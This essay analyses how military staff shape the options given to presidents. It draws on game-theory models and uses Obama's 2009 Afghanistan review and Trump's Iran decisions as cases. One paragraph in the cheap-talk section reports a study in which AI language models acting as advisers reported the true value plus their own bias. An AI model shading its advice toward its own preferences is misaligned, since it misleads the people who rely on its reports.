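A third message won't fit because the same condition makes each range longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three ranges would be at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8 long, which adds up to more than 1. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Truthful AI Advisors* that a bias of 0.01 leaves room for seven messages. At a bias of 0.25 or more, nothing useful gets through, a result restated in *Signaling Games for Log-Concave Distributions* (2020). Kono and Kandori (2021) later found mistakes in Crawford and Sobel's proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem.

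Averaged over all cases, the leader sends 0.5, the same as if he knew the truth each time. The staff's bias doesn't change his average decision, but it deprives him of information that both sides wanted him to have. His average squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if he ignored the staff and only 0.01 if he let them decide. A leader who keeps the decision and distrusts the advice can do worse than one who hands the decision over. If the bias is above roughly 0.29, however, he would do better to ignore the staff and guess than to let them decide. A leader who takes the staff's numbers at face value sends 0.1 too much every time. Cheap talk therefore lets staff steer a naive leader and makes a suspicious leader's decisions less precise. The habit of halving every troop request, which the planners then anticipate, looks like an example of this loss of precision.

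Communication can also fail completely. Dean (2017) points out in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk* that there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the adviser talks at random and the listener ignores him. The names of football teams would work as well as "low" and "high" if both sides knew the code, but a new president and an old staff may not share one.

Real advisers tend to be less calculating than this. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that people in laboratory versions of the game often reveal more than the theory predicts. When they put eight AI language models in the adviser's role, the models mostly reported the true number plus their own bias, so a listener who knew the bias could subtract it. Crawford and Sobel's result is better read as a limit on how much a fully strategic staff could convey than as a forecast of what officers will say.

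### Hiding options and forbidding them

A different problem arises when the leader can check any plan he receives but can't see which plans the staff kept back. Suppose a large plan, worth 10 to the staff and 4 to the leader, is always available. Sometimes a small plan, worth 6 to the staff and 9 to the leader, would also work. Doing nothing is worth 0 to both. If the leader approves anything better than nothing, the staff will submit only the large plan, even when they know the small one would work. Guo and Shmaya (2022), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, observe that a leader who must choose something from the list has no bargaining power. His power to reject the whole list is therefore worth protecting, and he gives it up if he accepts that "we have to do something."

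The leader can do better by ruling out some plans in advance, even some he would be glad to have. This is the central result of *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010). If he announces that he will not approve the large plan, the staff bring him the small one whenever it exists. When it doesn't, he gets nothing instead of the 4 he could have had. With these numbers, the ban leaves him better off on average if the small plan exists more than 44% of the time. Armstrong and Vickers's 2008 draft began with a question about company mergers. A regulator who values firms and consumers equally may still do well to block every merger that hurts consumers, because firms would otherwise propose only their most profitable one. In the draft, they add that if the subordinate has to search for projects, the leader may need to allow some he dislikes, or the subordinate won't bother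 to search.

Guo and Shmaya's solution is to make approval of the large plan uncertain. If the leader approves it slightly less than 60% of the time, it is worth slightly less than 6 to the staff on average, so they prefer to submit the small plan when they have it. The leader then gets 9 when the staff have the small plan, as he would under a ban, and an average of about 2.4 instead of nothing when they don't. But he must sometimes reject a plan he knows is better than inaction, and his staff will know that a president in a crisis will find this hard to do.

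A president can gain from allowing more than one plan on the list. Suppose he would approve the large plan 80% of the time if it were the only one offered, giving the staff an expected gain of 8 and him 3.2. If the staff add the small plan, he can choose each plan half the time. The staff still expect 8, so they lose nothing by revealing the small plan, and his expected gain roughly doubles to 6.5. Presidents don't choose war plans at random, but a leader who always picks his own favourite still gives his staff a reason to shorten the list. In Guo and Shmaya's model, two options are enough for the full benefit, one that the staff want and one that the leader wants.

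A leader may also want to remove the middle option. Armstrong and Vickers describe a 2005 model by the economist Dezső Szalay in which both sides want the same thing, but the subordinate must make an effort to find out the facts. Suppose an operation should be either full-scale or cancelled, with equal probability, and staff who don't know which can recommend a half-sized one. Using squared losses again, the half-sized operation gives them a loss of 0.25. If the leader forbids it, they must guess between the extremes, for an average loss of 0.5. If learning the truth takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.3, they will do the work only when the leader has removed the middle option. The drawback is that the right answer is sometimes in the middle. General Dempsey's account of officers picking the middle-risk option raises the concern that a moderate choice can be a way to avoid finding out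 the facts.

### Recommending what will sell

Staff may also recommend the wrong plan when they agree completely with the leader about which plan is best. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) describes a case where the only conflict is that the staff would rather do something than nothing, while the leader is less keen to act. Che and colleagues' slides give the example of a university department that wants to hire somebody. The dean can read the candidates' CVs, but the department is better at judging their research.

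Suppose a leader values inaction at 6 and his staff value it at 0. Air strikes are worth 8 to both in three cases out of four and 2 in the fourth, and only the staff know which case they are in. A training mission is always worth 5 to both. If the staff recommended the training mission in the bad case, the leader would do nothing, because 5 is less than 6. The staff prefer air strikes worth 2 to inaction worth 0, so they recommend air strikes every time. The leader accepts because air strikes are worth 6.5 on average. In the bad case, both get 2 when a training mission would have given them 5. Honest advice would have given the leader 7.5 on average, because he would have done nothing in the bad case.

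Economists call this pandering. It is hard to call it sabotage, because the staff choose the best plan they think the president will accept. Something similar may have happened in November 1964, when Johnson's working group limited its options to what it believed he wanted. However, its members disagreed far more about the merits than the staff in this model do.

### What a throwaway option needs in order to work

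The throwaway option does not fit easily into any of these models. Suppose a leader wants to send 10,000 troops but must choose between 0 and 18,000. He chooses 18,000, which is closer. If the staff add an option to send 60,000, he ranks it last and still chooses 18,000. An option he would never pick can't change his choice if his ranking of the others is fixed.

A throwaway option can change the president's choice if it changes what he believes. He may infer from the 60,000 figure that the planners think the enemy is stronger than he had supposed. But if he suspects that they would have listed it whatever the enemy's strength, he learns nothing from it. An earlier working-paper version of *Pandering to Persuade* gives the related result that a project becomes more acceptable when the alternatives are stronger. A recommendation is better evidence of a project's quality if the adviser passed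 over good alternatives to make it. A throwaway is a bad alternative, so an adviser's preference for another option over it is poor evidence that the other option is good.

Staff who add a throwaway option to make another plan look moderate are relying on context-dependent choice. They expect the leader's preference between two plans to depend on a third that he will reject.

A throwaway option could also influence a leader with fixed preferences, in two ways. First, it can displace an option he would have preferred. If a briefing holds three options and the throwaway replaces a plan for 12,000 troops, he ends up with 18,000 because he never saw the smaller plan. The throwaway also makes the omission harder to notice. Second, it can give him political cover. A president who rejects a proposal for 60,000 troops can tell the public that he restrained his generals. He may value that cover enough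 to change his decision, though his view of the military merits stays the same.

### Generals as agents

The political scientist Peter Feaver applied this kind of economics to soldiers in *Armed Servants* (2003). His approach, agency theory, treats civilian leaders as principals who hire the military as their agent. Soldiers are "working" when they do what the civilians would want if the civilians knew everything the soldiers know. They are "shirking" when they pursue their own preferences. A general who works hard to prepare an inflated estimate is therefore shirking, as is one who leaks a plan or deliberately delays an order.

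Civilians decide how closely to monitor the military, and officers decide whether to work or shirk based on how much they disagree with the policy, how likely civilians are to notice shirking, and how likely they are to punish it. In a simplified version, an officer gains 2 by shirking and loses 10 if he is punished. If civilians catch him half the time and punish 30% of those they catch, his expected loss is 1.5, so he shirks. If they catch him 60% of the time, his expected loss rises to 1.8, and he still shirks. If they catch him only half the time but punish half of those they catch, his expected loss is 2.5, and he works. Monitoring does little if officers don't expect to be punished for what it uncovers, and punishing a popular general is politically damaging. Feaver used this model to explain the friction of the 1990s, when officers resisted civilians who were watching them closely.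 He thought that the two sides' views had moved apart and that officers had come to expect less punishment.

Feaver's theory implies that closer monitoring improves behaviour by making shirking riskier, while Aghion and Tirole's implies that it discourages staff from looking for good projects. Aghion and Tirole explain that monitoring does deter bad behaviour when everyone knows in advance what the wrong action is, as with embezzlement. Closer checks should therefore deter an officer from hiding a lower troop estimate. But if he expects the White House to rewrite whatever he sends, he may stop trying to think of clever alternatives. Presidents face both problems at once, often with the same staff.

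### Several advisers, repeated dealings and honest disagreement

Most of these models have one adviser and one decision. A second adviser can make a large difference even if he is just as biased as the first. If the cheap-talk example also had an adviser who wanted 0.1 less than the right force, and the two reported separately, they could together tell the leader whether the right number is below 0.2, between 0.2 and 0.8, or above 0.8. His average squared error would fall from 0.031 to 0.019. He would lose this advantage if they agreed on a joint message beforehand, as the Pentagon habitually does when it brings a single position to the White House.

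Dealing with each other repeatedly could restrain both sides. If staff exaggerate today, nobody may believe them next year. Aghion and Tirole sketch how a leader might build a reputation for overruling subordinates only on important matters, so that the subordinates keep working on the rest. But presidents and senior officers change jobs every few years, so neither side has much time to earn a reputation or benefit from one.

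A more serious omission is honest disagreement about facts. In these models everyone agrees on the odds, and conflict arises because people want different things. In the cheap-talk example, a general who sincerely believes that small operations fail would look just like a biased officer. A president who discounted his advice would be correcting for a bias that didn't exist, and if the general was right about small operations, the president would send too few troops. Feaver's definition has the same problem. To say whether the general is working or shirking, we have to know what a fully informed president would want, and that depends on which of them is right about the war.

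## What happened in the 2009 Afghanistan review?

When Barack Obama became president in January 2009, American troops had been in Afghanistan for more than seven years. They had overthrown the Taliban government in 2001 because it sheltered al-Qaeda, and about 35,000 were now fighting a Taliban insurgency. That autumn Obama and his advisers spent three months reviewing the war, and he complained several times that his officers were giving him only one real option.

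Most of the detail about those meetings comes from two reconstructions. Peter Baker interviewed dozens of participants for a *New York Times* article that appeared five days after Obama announced his decision. The National Security Forum (2009) reprinted it in full. For *Obama's Wars*, Woodward (2010) drew on interviews with more than a hundred people, and on notes and documents from the meetings. The two accounts agree on the main dates and the final troop number, but differ on the size of some options and on who proposed the date for starting to withdraw.

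### A strategy that people read in two ways

Bruce Riedel, who had placed his preferred option between two unappealing ones, ran Obama's first review of the war from 10 February to 27 March. Obama ordered 21,000 more troops before Riedel finished, bringing the force to 68,000. The March strategy's core goal was to disrupt, dismantle and eventually defeat al-Qaeda and to prevent its return to Afghanistan or Pakistan, a goal the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2009) restated in December. The strategy also included fighting the Taliban harder and providing more civilian aid. Nobody had settled how thoroughly the United States had to beat the Taliban to keep al-Qaeda out.

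General Stanley McChrystal took command in Afghanistan in June. At the end of August he sent Washington an assessment that warned of "mission failure" without more troops. He favoured counterinsurgency, in which soldiers protect the population and help build a government that people will support. This approach takes far more troops than hunting individual terrorists. According to Baker, some of Obama's advisers thought McChrystal had read the March strategy more ambitiously than the president intended.

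Officers who followed their doctrine and planned from a stated objective would have taken the March strategy as settled and asked how many troops it required. One participant told Baker of a "head-snapping" moment in early October when the military realised that Obama was starting again almost from scratch. As late as 30 October, General George Casey, the head of the Army, told Obama that he understood the mission to be defeating the Taliban. Obama said it was to disrupt them, and Casey replied that this made a big difference to the number of troops required.

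The National Security Council had set out the narrower aim in a memo eight days before that conversation. Unclear guidance is therefore a good explanation for the narrow range of options McChrystal sent in September, but a weaker one for the options Obama saw in November.

### Three options and a leak

Obama's first meeting with his advisers was on 13 September. About a week later *The Washington Post* published McChrystal's secret assessment, which somebody had leaked to Woodward. On 1 October, after a speech in London, someone asked McChrystal whether a narrower mission like the one Vice President Joe Biden favoured would succeed. "The short answer is no," he said. White House officials were furious, and Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, publicly scolded advisers who did not keep their advice private.

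By then McChrystal had written his troop request. On 25 September he handed it over on paper, at an air base in Germany, to Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and General David Petraeus, the head of Central Command. Baker lists three options:

- 80,000 more troops for a counterinsurgency campaign throughout the country
- 40,000 to reinforce the south and east, where the Taliban were strongest
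- 10,000 to 15,000, mainly to train Afghan forces

Woodward puts the largest option at 85,000 troops and the smallest at 10,000 to 11,000. At the time, ABC News' *The President's 3 Options on Afghanistan Troops* gave the lowest option as no additional troops and described the 40,000 that McChrystal recommended as the "middle" one. The accounts differ on the extremes, but McChrystal's choice is the middle option in all of them.

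Elisabeth Bumiller, a Pentagon correspondent, said in PBS's *How Would Obama's Troops Decision Impact Afghan War* that the White House quickly discarded the top option as more than the army could supply, which left a real range of 10,000 to 40,000 troops. When Obama's team first went through the numbers on 9 October, some of them were surprised to find nothing in between. A senior official asked Baker why there had been no option for 25,000, then answered himself, "It would have been too tempting." He was guessing at the planners' motives, and they might have left the gap in good faith if they thought that training needed about 10,000 troops and that protecting even part of the population needed 40,000.

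Obama also shortened the menu himself. On 30 September he told his advisers that leaving Afghanistan was off the table.

### Cartwright's 20,000

Biden wanted more raids on insurgents and more training for Afghan forces, with far fewer than 40,000 extra troops. He called this counterterrorism plus, but had no troop number or military plan. According to Woodward, the White House staff asked the Pentagon to evaluate the idea, and Gates passed the request to McChrystal, who sent back a two-page paper explaining why it would fail. McChrystal argued that raids depend on knowing where insurgents are, which soldiers learn from the villagers they live among. Biden answered that the 68,000 troops already in Afghanistan could collect that information. McChrystal had run special operations in Iraq and knew this kind of fighting better than almost anyone. But he was also judging a rival to his own plan,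 and two pages was very little analysis of an idea the vice president was pressing.

Biden then turned to General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who designed the "hybrid option." It would send 10,000 troops to pursue the Taliban and 10,000 to train Afghans. Cartwright thought that soldiers guarding one area became stationary targets and left the enemy free to move everywhere else.

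Mullen refused to let the plan leave the Pentagon. "We're not providing that," he told Cartwright, who replied that he would not withhold options. By law, a member of the Joint Chiefs may give the president advice that differs from the chairman's, and the chairman must pass it on. James Jones, the national security adviser and a retired Marine general, was appalled by Mullen's inflexibility but uneasy about Cartwright going around his superior. The dispute ended when Obama heard about the plan and ordered Gates and Mullen to present it.

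This is the clearest sign in the review of an officer trying to keep an option from the president. The account comes from Woodward, and Baker's article doesn't mention Cartwright. Mullen may have been protecting his position as the channel for military advice as much as suppressing a plan he disliked. On 14 October he also objected to a memo that Petraeus had handed round on making peace with insurgents, even though Petraeus agreed with him about troop numbers. Obama had asked for the briefing and Gates had cleared the memo, but Petraeus collected the copies and briefed the president aloud instead.

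That afternoon Mullen led a four-hour war game to compare 40,000 troops with 20,000. He put a series of questions to the group instead of playing each plan through against an opponent's responses. Petraeus said he knew of no way to war-game counterinsurgency. He and Mullen left believing that 20,000 would not work, while Cartwright thought his option was still viable. Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, had proposed the exercise and once run the Joint Staff's war-gaming agency. He called the session a good warm-up and asked when the next one would be, but Mullen and Petraeus did not intend to hold another.

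### "You have given me one option"

On 26 October Obama met Gates and Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, without any military officers present. His budget director had just estimated that McChrystal's plan would cost $889 billion over ten years. "We have 40,000 and nothing," Obama said, and asked why 15,000 to 20,000 would not be enough. Gates and Clinton supported most of McChrystal's request, but thought the last of its four brigades, each with roughly 10,000 troops, could wait.

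Obama also objected to how McChrystal had calculated the size of the Afghan forces. Counterinsurgency planners use a rule of thumb of one soldier or police officer for every 40 to 50 people. McChrystal wanted 400,000 Afghans alongside 148,000 American and NATO troops, or about one for every 52 of the country's 28.4 million people. Obama complained that the analysis went no further than this calculation, and Gates agreed that 400,000 was neither necessary nor desirable.

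The White House formally asked Gates for an alternative the next day. On 30 October, Obama told the Joint Chiefs that he had one option framed as three, and wanted three real ones. The same day, Gates sent him Option 2A, which would add 30,000 to 35,000 troops in three brigades and have allies supply some of the difference. A senior defense official told Baker that Gates wanted a number that was "smaller and easier to swallow" but still gave McChrystal what he needed.

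At the eighth meeting, on 11 November, Mullen presented four options and said that the forces for the largest, 85,000 troops, did not exist. The commanders said that 20,000 could not achieve the mission, and Petraeus cited the war game as proof. Blair and Cartwright, who might have corrected Petraeus, were absent. Obama said he would accept the commanders' conclusion if they had war-gamed it. The remaining options were 40,000 troops and Option 2A, which postponed the decision on the fourth brigade until December 2010. When Obama asked whether Option 2A was simply the 40,000 plan without the last brigade, McChrystal said yes.

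*Military thwarted president seeking choice in Afghanistan* (Woodward, 2010), a newspaper extract from Woodward's book, quotes Obama as saying, "So what's my option? You have given me one option." The book has the milder wording "essentially given me one option". Mullen answered that they had tried to present a range of options. When Obama pressed him, Mullen paused and said, "Well, yes, sir."

Baker does not report this exchange. In his account of the meeting, as in part of Woodward's, Obama is angry about the timetable. A chart showed the force taking more than a year to build up, and according to Woodward it would peak at 108,000 and take six years to return to 68,000. Obama wanted the curve "pushed to the left", so that troops arrived and left sooner. Other reports support the general picture. The Los Angeles Times' *Obama, war council to review Afghanistan troop options* gave a lower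 range for the four options, from fewer than 10,000 troops to 40,000, but reported that all of them kept some elements of counterinsurgency. Gates publicly confirmed that week that the president wanted something different, according to PBS's *Competing Philosophies Emerge in Review of Afghan Strategy*.

Gates told Obama on 11 November that they owed him another option. Woodward writes that "it never came", which is a little harsh, because Petraeus promised to get the troops in by the middle of 2010 and the Pentagon rewrote its schedule to raise the first wave from 10,000 troops to 18,000. The staff changed the timing quickly once Obama made clear what he wanted, but they did not produce a plan with a different purpose.

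Another option emerged almost by accident on 23 November, when Obama asked what the commanders would do if Congress refused to pay for 40,000 troops. McChrystal said he would go to a "Plan B" of pulling back to the main population centres, training Afghan forces and continuing to attack the insurgents' refuges. Cartwright pointed out that this was essentially the hybrid option. Petraeus called it a recipe for slow defeat. Several of Obama's aides thought it sounded plausible and wondered why nobody had offered it before.

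### The order

Obama told his aides on 25 November that he had decided on 30,000 troops, the low end of Option 2A. Thomas Donilon, the deputy national security adviser, then raised a Pentagon request for another 4,500 "enablers", meaning logistics, communications and medical staff. "I'm done doing this!" Obama said. When they met later that day, Gates asked for the 4,500 and a reserve of 10 percent, or 3,000 troops. Obama had already worked out that this would bring the total to 37,500, in which case he might as well go to 40,000.

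The late request has an ordinary explanation, though it looks like an attempt by the commanders to win back bit by bit what they had lost. It had been waiting since the summer, and an army that sends combat brigades does need enablers such as medics and people to clear mines. Donilon objected that the brigades' numbers already included some of these functions. Obama ruled that the enablers had to come out of the 30,000, and allowed Gates the extra 3,000 only in exceptional circumstances.

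On 27 November, Obama dictated six pages of orders. According to Woodward, the Pentagon kept sending back wider missions while Obama worked, and Obama kept removing them. Two days later he gave the orders to his senior advisers in the Oval Office and asked anyone who disagreed to say so, but nobody did. The troops would begin to leave in July 2011. Baker credits Mullen with finding that date at Obama's direction, while Woodward credits Gates with the time frame and quotes Obama saying that the date was on the Pentagon's own chart.

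| Option | Extra troops | Mission | Main sponsor | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide counterinsurgency | 80,000 (Baker) or 85,000 (Woodward) | Protect people throughout the country | None, though McChrystal listed it | Everyone agreed that the troops were not available |
| McChrystal's request | 40,000 | Protect people in the south and east | McChrystal, Petraeus and Mullen | Obama rejected the full number |
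| Option 2A | 30,000–35,000 | Much the same, with the fourth brigade postponed | Gates | Obama took the low end and changed the timetable |
| Hybrid | 20,000 | Pursue the Taliban and train Afghan forces | Cartwright and Biden | Mullen tried to withhold it, and the commanders called it unworkable |
| Trainers | 10,000–15,000 | Train Afghan forces | None, though McChrystal listed it | Obama kept it as a fallback |
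| Final order | 30,000, plus up to 3,000 | Degrade the Taliban and hand over to Afghan forces from July 2011 | Obama | He issued it on 29 November |

### Did the menu decide the outcome?

The options Obama was given probably had little influence on whether he sent more troops. He had campaigned on a bigger effort in Afghanistan, had already sent 21,000 troops and had ruled out leaving. By late October, Baker reports, he was ready to send more if he could find a strategy that would not lead to an endless war. Even the smallest options would have increased the number of troops.

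The menu's influence is easier to see in how many troops Obama sent. On 26 October he had asked about sending 15,000 to 20,000. If he wanted 20,000, and his fallback was 10,000 trainers if he rejected the commanders' plan, Romer and Rosenthal's take-it-or-leave-it model predicts that he would accept anything up to 30,000, which is as far from 20,000 as 10,000 is. That matches the 30,000 he sent, but he may not have had a fixed number in mind, and if he wanted 15,000, the limit would have been 20,000. Baker also reports that he moved towards a larger force as he learned more about the consequences of failure.

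Cartwright noticed that the final number, 30,000, was halfway between his own 20,000 and McChrystal's 40,000. It was also halfway between the 35,000 that Gates had recently been seeking and the 25,000 that Cartwright by then thought was about right. He concluded that Obama had picked it to keep his team together. If so, the hybrid option mattered because it gave Obama a lower number to bargain from, even though he never seriously considered adopting it after 11 November.

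Two of Obama's civilian advisers also kept smaller options from him. In October Jones drafted a recommendation for two American brigades, about 20,000 troops, with Afghan and NATO forces making up the rest, but he never sent it. Richard Holbrooke, the special representative for Afghanistan and Pakistan, told Clinton privately that he would send 20,000 and keep another 20,000 on standby, but he did not press this on the president. Either man could have given the smaller force a senior civilian sponsor when one would have helped most.

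Obama had the most control over the mission and its length. He refused to commit to 400,000 Afghan troops and police, wrote limits on the mission into his orders and set a date for troops to begin coming home, which no commander had originally proposed. The Gazette's *Finger pushing*, which draws on interviews with more than a dozen officials, also describes a plan with that date and fewer troops than McChrystal wanted. It reports that the troop number and the timing were among the last things settled.

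It is unclear how much these changes meant in practice. Obama had told his aides to avoid the word "counterinsurgency" in public, but on the day of his speech Garamone (2009) reported in *President explains strategic choices, calls for unity*, an article for the armed forces' own press service, that the 30,000 troops were going to carry out counterinsurgency operations. The following Sunday Gates said on television, "There isn't a deadline." The handover would begin in July 2011, and its pace would depend on conditions at the time. The troops would still protect the main population centres, as McChrystal had wanted.

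### Pressure that did not come from the menu

Some of the pressure on Obama to send a large number of troops was unrelated to how the staff drew up the options. Leon Panetta, the director of the CIA, told colleagues that no Democratic president could go against military advice, especially if he had asked for it. Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator, advised the White House to choose a number "that began with 3" if it wanted Republican votes. Donilon warned that Gates might resign if Obama sent only the trainers, and Obama had told Jones that he did not want to break with Gates.

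Even a perfectly balanced briefing would not have removed any of these pressures, which pushed Obama in more than one direction. He insisted to his aides that it would be politically easier to send 10,000 trainers and tell a tired public that this was the way out. Karl Eikenberry, the ambassador in Kabul and a retired general, argued against a large troop increase in a cable that White House officials had asked him to write, and somebody leaked it. Biden, Donilon and others held private meetings of their own to get Biden's alternative a hearing. Gates and the commanders were manoeuvring too, and they were better organised.

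Vika argues in a master's thesis, *The Essence of Obama's War*, that the leak of McChrystal's assessment and pressure from Congress forced Obama into quick decisions. The leak certainly made it harder for Obama to refuse the general, but it seems less likely to have hurried him. He took another two months and told Woodward's sources that he had prolonged the review to get away from the events of early autumn.

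### Who told the story, and why

The people who described these meetings had reputations to protect. Obama's critics had accused him of dithering, and *Weekend Papers Detail White House Afghanistan Review* (Arkedis, 2009) suggested that the White House wanted the long newspaper reconstructions to correct that impression. The National Security Forum made much the same point in a sarcastic note introducing Baker's article. Baker portrays Obama as a patient questioner who takes control of a war, which is how his aides would have liked him to appear. But Baker checked participants' accounts against each other and included the White House's own quarrels.

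By the time Woodward's book came out, Obama's aides had reason to prefer a different version, in which the generals had given him no choice, because it would help them if the war went badly. Woodward says that key aides shared notes and "assisted extensively with their interpretations", and his narrative often follows the thoughts of Donilon and Douglas Lute, another White House adviser. He also gives Petraeus's and Cartwright's views, and prints remarks that embarrass nearly everyone. His account needs further care because he was involved in the events himself, as the reporter who received the leaked assessment. The journal *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, in its review of *Obama's Wars*, accepted that Obama could do little more than approve one of two similar troop increases, but warned that the book was not a comprehensive account.

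Brookings' *An Obama Story Bob Woodward Doesn't Tell* draws a more reassuring lesson from the same book. It argues that Obama approved most of McChrystal's request despite objections from retired officers on his own White House staff, which suggests that he heard both sides and chose. This usefully corrects the picture of a trapped president, but Obama could also have approved most of the request because nobody had developed a smaller plan.

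Gates denied that the commanders had a coordinated plan to force Obama's hand. He was in a good position to know, but he was also responsible for the options Obama was given and had designed the one Obama chose. His denial is more credible because Obama, who had good reason to doubt it, later wrote that he was inclined to believe him. Obama added that the episode showed how accustomed the military had become to getting whatever it wanted.

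### The argument in *Foreign Affairs*

The scholars Risa Brooks, Jim Golby and Heidi Urben used the review as evidence in "Crisis of Command", a 2021 article in *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that civilian control had been eroding for decades, and that military leaders "limit or engineer civilians' options" so that they can run wars as they see fit. They wrote that the generals had boxed Obama in.

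Schake, in *The Process Is Working*, a reply in the same journal, objected that the article she was answering had left out the Pentagon's civilians. Gates and Michèle Flournoy, his top policy official, had helped develop the counterinsurgency strategy and defended it in the debate. Schake saw a quarrel between the Defense Department and the White House, not between officers and civilians. She also pointed out that the generals had accepted less than they wanted. She argued that when officers' views reach Congress, the president can still overrule them but has to do so in public and face the political consequences.

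Feaver, who wrote *Armed Servants*, also thought the word "crisis" too strong. In *A Stormy but Durable Marriage* he argued that civilian control means elected leaders make the decisions, including bad ones. He counted the 2009 surge, with what he called its arbitrary timetable, as a decision civilians had made.

In their response, Brooks, Golby and Urben conceded that senior civilians had supported the surge and that Obama made the final decision. But the law requires the chairman to prepare options as well as a recommendation, and they argued that officers had kept some alternatives, including a coherent counterterrorism plan, out of consideration by developing them slowly or incompletely. They added that the commanders had made the surge more difficult to refuse. McChrystal had spoken out in London, Petraeus had urged a sympathetic journalist to write in favour of the surge, and Gates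 himself blamed McChrystal's office for the leak. Brooks, Golby and Urben also quoted Feaver, who had written in 2009 that the leak made it harder for Obama to reject a request for more troops.

Schake is right that officials did not divide neatly into military and civilian camps. But Gates's support for the surge does not answer the criticism of the options Obama was given. It may help explain the lack of serious alternatives, because the official best placed to demand one from the officers largely agreed with them. The charge of delay is also partly right. Mullen did resist the hybrid option, but Obama saw it on 11 November, eighteen days before he issued his order. Much of the disagreement is about what civilian control requires. Obama plainly had the final say, but he did not have several well-developed plans to choose from, and Schake and Feaver say little about whether he was entitled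 to them.

### What would have had to be different

To show that the options Obama was given decided the outcome, we would have to know what he would have done with better ones. The commanders would have needed to work out the 20,000-troop plan as thoroughly as the 40,000-troop plan by early October, including its deployment schedule, costs and risks, and someone with Gates's standing would have had to say that it could work. The leak, the speech in London and the pressure from Congress would have to stay the same, because changing them could also have affected his decision.

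Obama's question about 15,000 to 20,000 troops suggests that he would have seriously considered a credible plan of that size, but his actions at the end of November suggest that he might still have rejected it. When Biden said it would not be so bad if the Afghan government fell, Obama replied that the risk was too great. On 28 November Lute, a serving general, told him that he did not have to go ahead with the surge, and that the plan looked more like a gamble than a calculated risk. Obama thanked him for his candour and went ahead. Since Obama often settled between competing proposals, a credible plan for 20,000 might well have reduced the final number by several thousand, but it is much less likely to have prevented a surge.

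Obama would also have needed someone to carry it out. At the same meeting, Colonel John Tien, a White House staff member, said he did not see how Obama could defy his commanders. If the president thanked McChrystal for his assessment and then told him to do something else, Tien said, Obama would probably have to replace him.

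## What happened when a president did not respond as advisers expected?

A staff that wants to steer a president has to predict how he will react. Officials who add an option for show count on him to reject it, and officers who describe a plan's dangers usually hope he will consider them. Two of Donald Trump's decisions about Iran, six years apart, suggest what can happen when these predictions fail. Most of the evidence comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, and many had reason to distance themselves from the result.

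### The killing of Qassem Soleimani

Major General Qassem Soleimani led the Quds Force, the part of Iran's Revolutionary Guard that works with allied militias abroad. On 27 December 2019 one of those militias, Kataib Hezbollah, fired more than 30 rockets at an Iraqi base in Kirkuk, killing an American contractor and wounding four American service members.

The next day officials gave Trump a list of possible responses, which included strikes on Iranian ships, on missile facilities and on Iranian-backed militias in Iraq, according to a *New York Times* article reprinted by Firstpost. The Pentagon added killing Soleimani mainly to make the other options seem reasonable. Trump rejected that option and chose to strike the militia. On 31 December protesters stormed the American embassy compound in Baghdad, and Trump grew angry as he watched on television. By late Thursday 2 January he had decided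 to kill Soleimani, and on 3 January an American drone destroyed the general's convoy as it left Baghdad airport. The *Times* reported that top Pentagon officials were stunned.

NBC News gave a different reason why the option was on the list. Five current and former senior officials said that Trump had authorised killing Soleimani in June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, but only if Iranian aggression killed an American. The contractor's death met that condition, though Trump still had to give final approval. Officials also told NBC that Mark Esper, the secretary of defense, presented the arguments for and against the killing and made clear that he favoured it. At a later meeting, military leaders showed Trump estimates that killing Soleimani at an airport late at night would cause fewer casualties than the other options.

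A third account, The Day's *National security advisers didn't expect Trump to order attack on Soleimani*, relies on one unnamed senior official for its description of the meeting. He said that Trump unexpectedly picked the option from a slide of follow-up steps at his Florida resort, partly at the urging of advisers who favoured a hard line on Iran. The newspaper dates this to Monday 30 December, while the *Times* reports that Esper and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, travelled there on Sunday. On either date, Trump chose before the embassy attack, so his anger at the television pictures cannot have first prompted the choice. Perhaps he gave a provisional order in Florida and confirmed it on Thursday, but none of the three outlets reported that.

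Esper and Milley declined to comment to the *Times*. Milley's spokeswoman said that some of the other sources' characterisations were false, but did not say which. Officials' incentives also changed between the two articles. The *Times* published within two days of the killing, when officials feared Iranian reprisals and had good reason to say they had never meant Trump to choose it. NBC published after Iran had retaliated without killing any Americans, when it was safer for officials to say they had supported the decision.

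### Was it a throwaway option?

If the *Times* is right, including the throwaway option may have worked at first. Trump chose a milder response on 28 December, though he might have done so anyway. The tactic failed days later because circumstances had changed and the option was still available. The staff had predicted how he would decide on one day, but a president who has seen an option can return to it later.

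Even a small chance that the president will pick a throwaway option can make it not worth including. Suppose the staff gain 10 when he picks their favourite option, and adding a throwaway makes this 20 percentage points more likely. Adding it therefore gains them 2 on average. If they lose 100 when he picks the throwaway, a 2% chance of that cancels the gain. Officials had some grounds for expecting a refusal in 2019, since George W. Bush and Barack Obama had both rejected killing Soleimani as too provocative. But once an American had died, anyone who knew about the June directive would have been reckless to put the chance as low as 2%.

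If NBC is right, the option was a serious proposal with a powerful sponsor, not a throwaway, and it was on the list because of Trump's own earlier decision. Any steering would then have come from Esper's support and the casualty estimates. NBC did not report whether those estimates included Americans who might die in Iranian retaliation. If they covered only deaths at the target, they would have made the option look safer than it was, because its main danger came afterwards.

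Both accounts could be partly true, because the Pentagon's planners and its secretary may have wanted different things. A planner could have added the option for contrast, and Esper could then have argued for it. Whether a decoy works therefore depends on how every influential person at the briefing responds to it, not only the president. Early drafts of the slides, or messages between the people who wrote them, might show whether the option was meant as a decoy. The evidence is good that Trump chose an option some of his advisers expected him to reject, but much weaker that they included it as a decoy.

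### Caine's plans and warnings, February 2026

Early in 2026 Trump considered a much larger attack on Iran while his envoys were negotiating over its nuclear programme. For *Balancing act*, the CNN reporters Bertrand, Cohen and Britzky interviewed ten current and former officials about the advice General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave him. Trump had pressed Caine for weeks for a wide range of plans. They ran from strikes on missile and nuclear sites to killing Iran's top leaders in order to bring down the government. Their aims varied far more than those of the options Obama saw in 2009.

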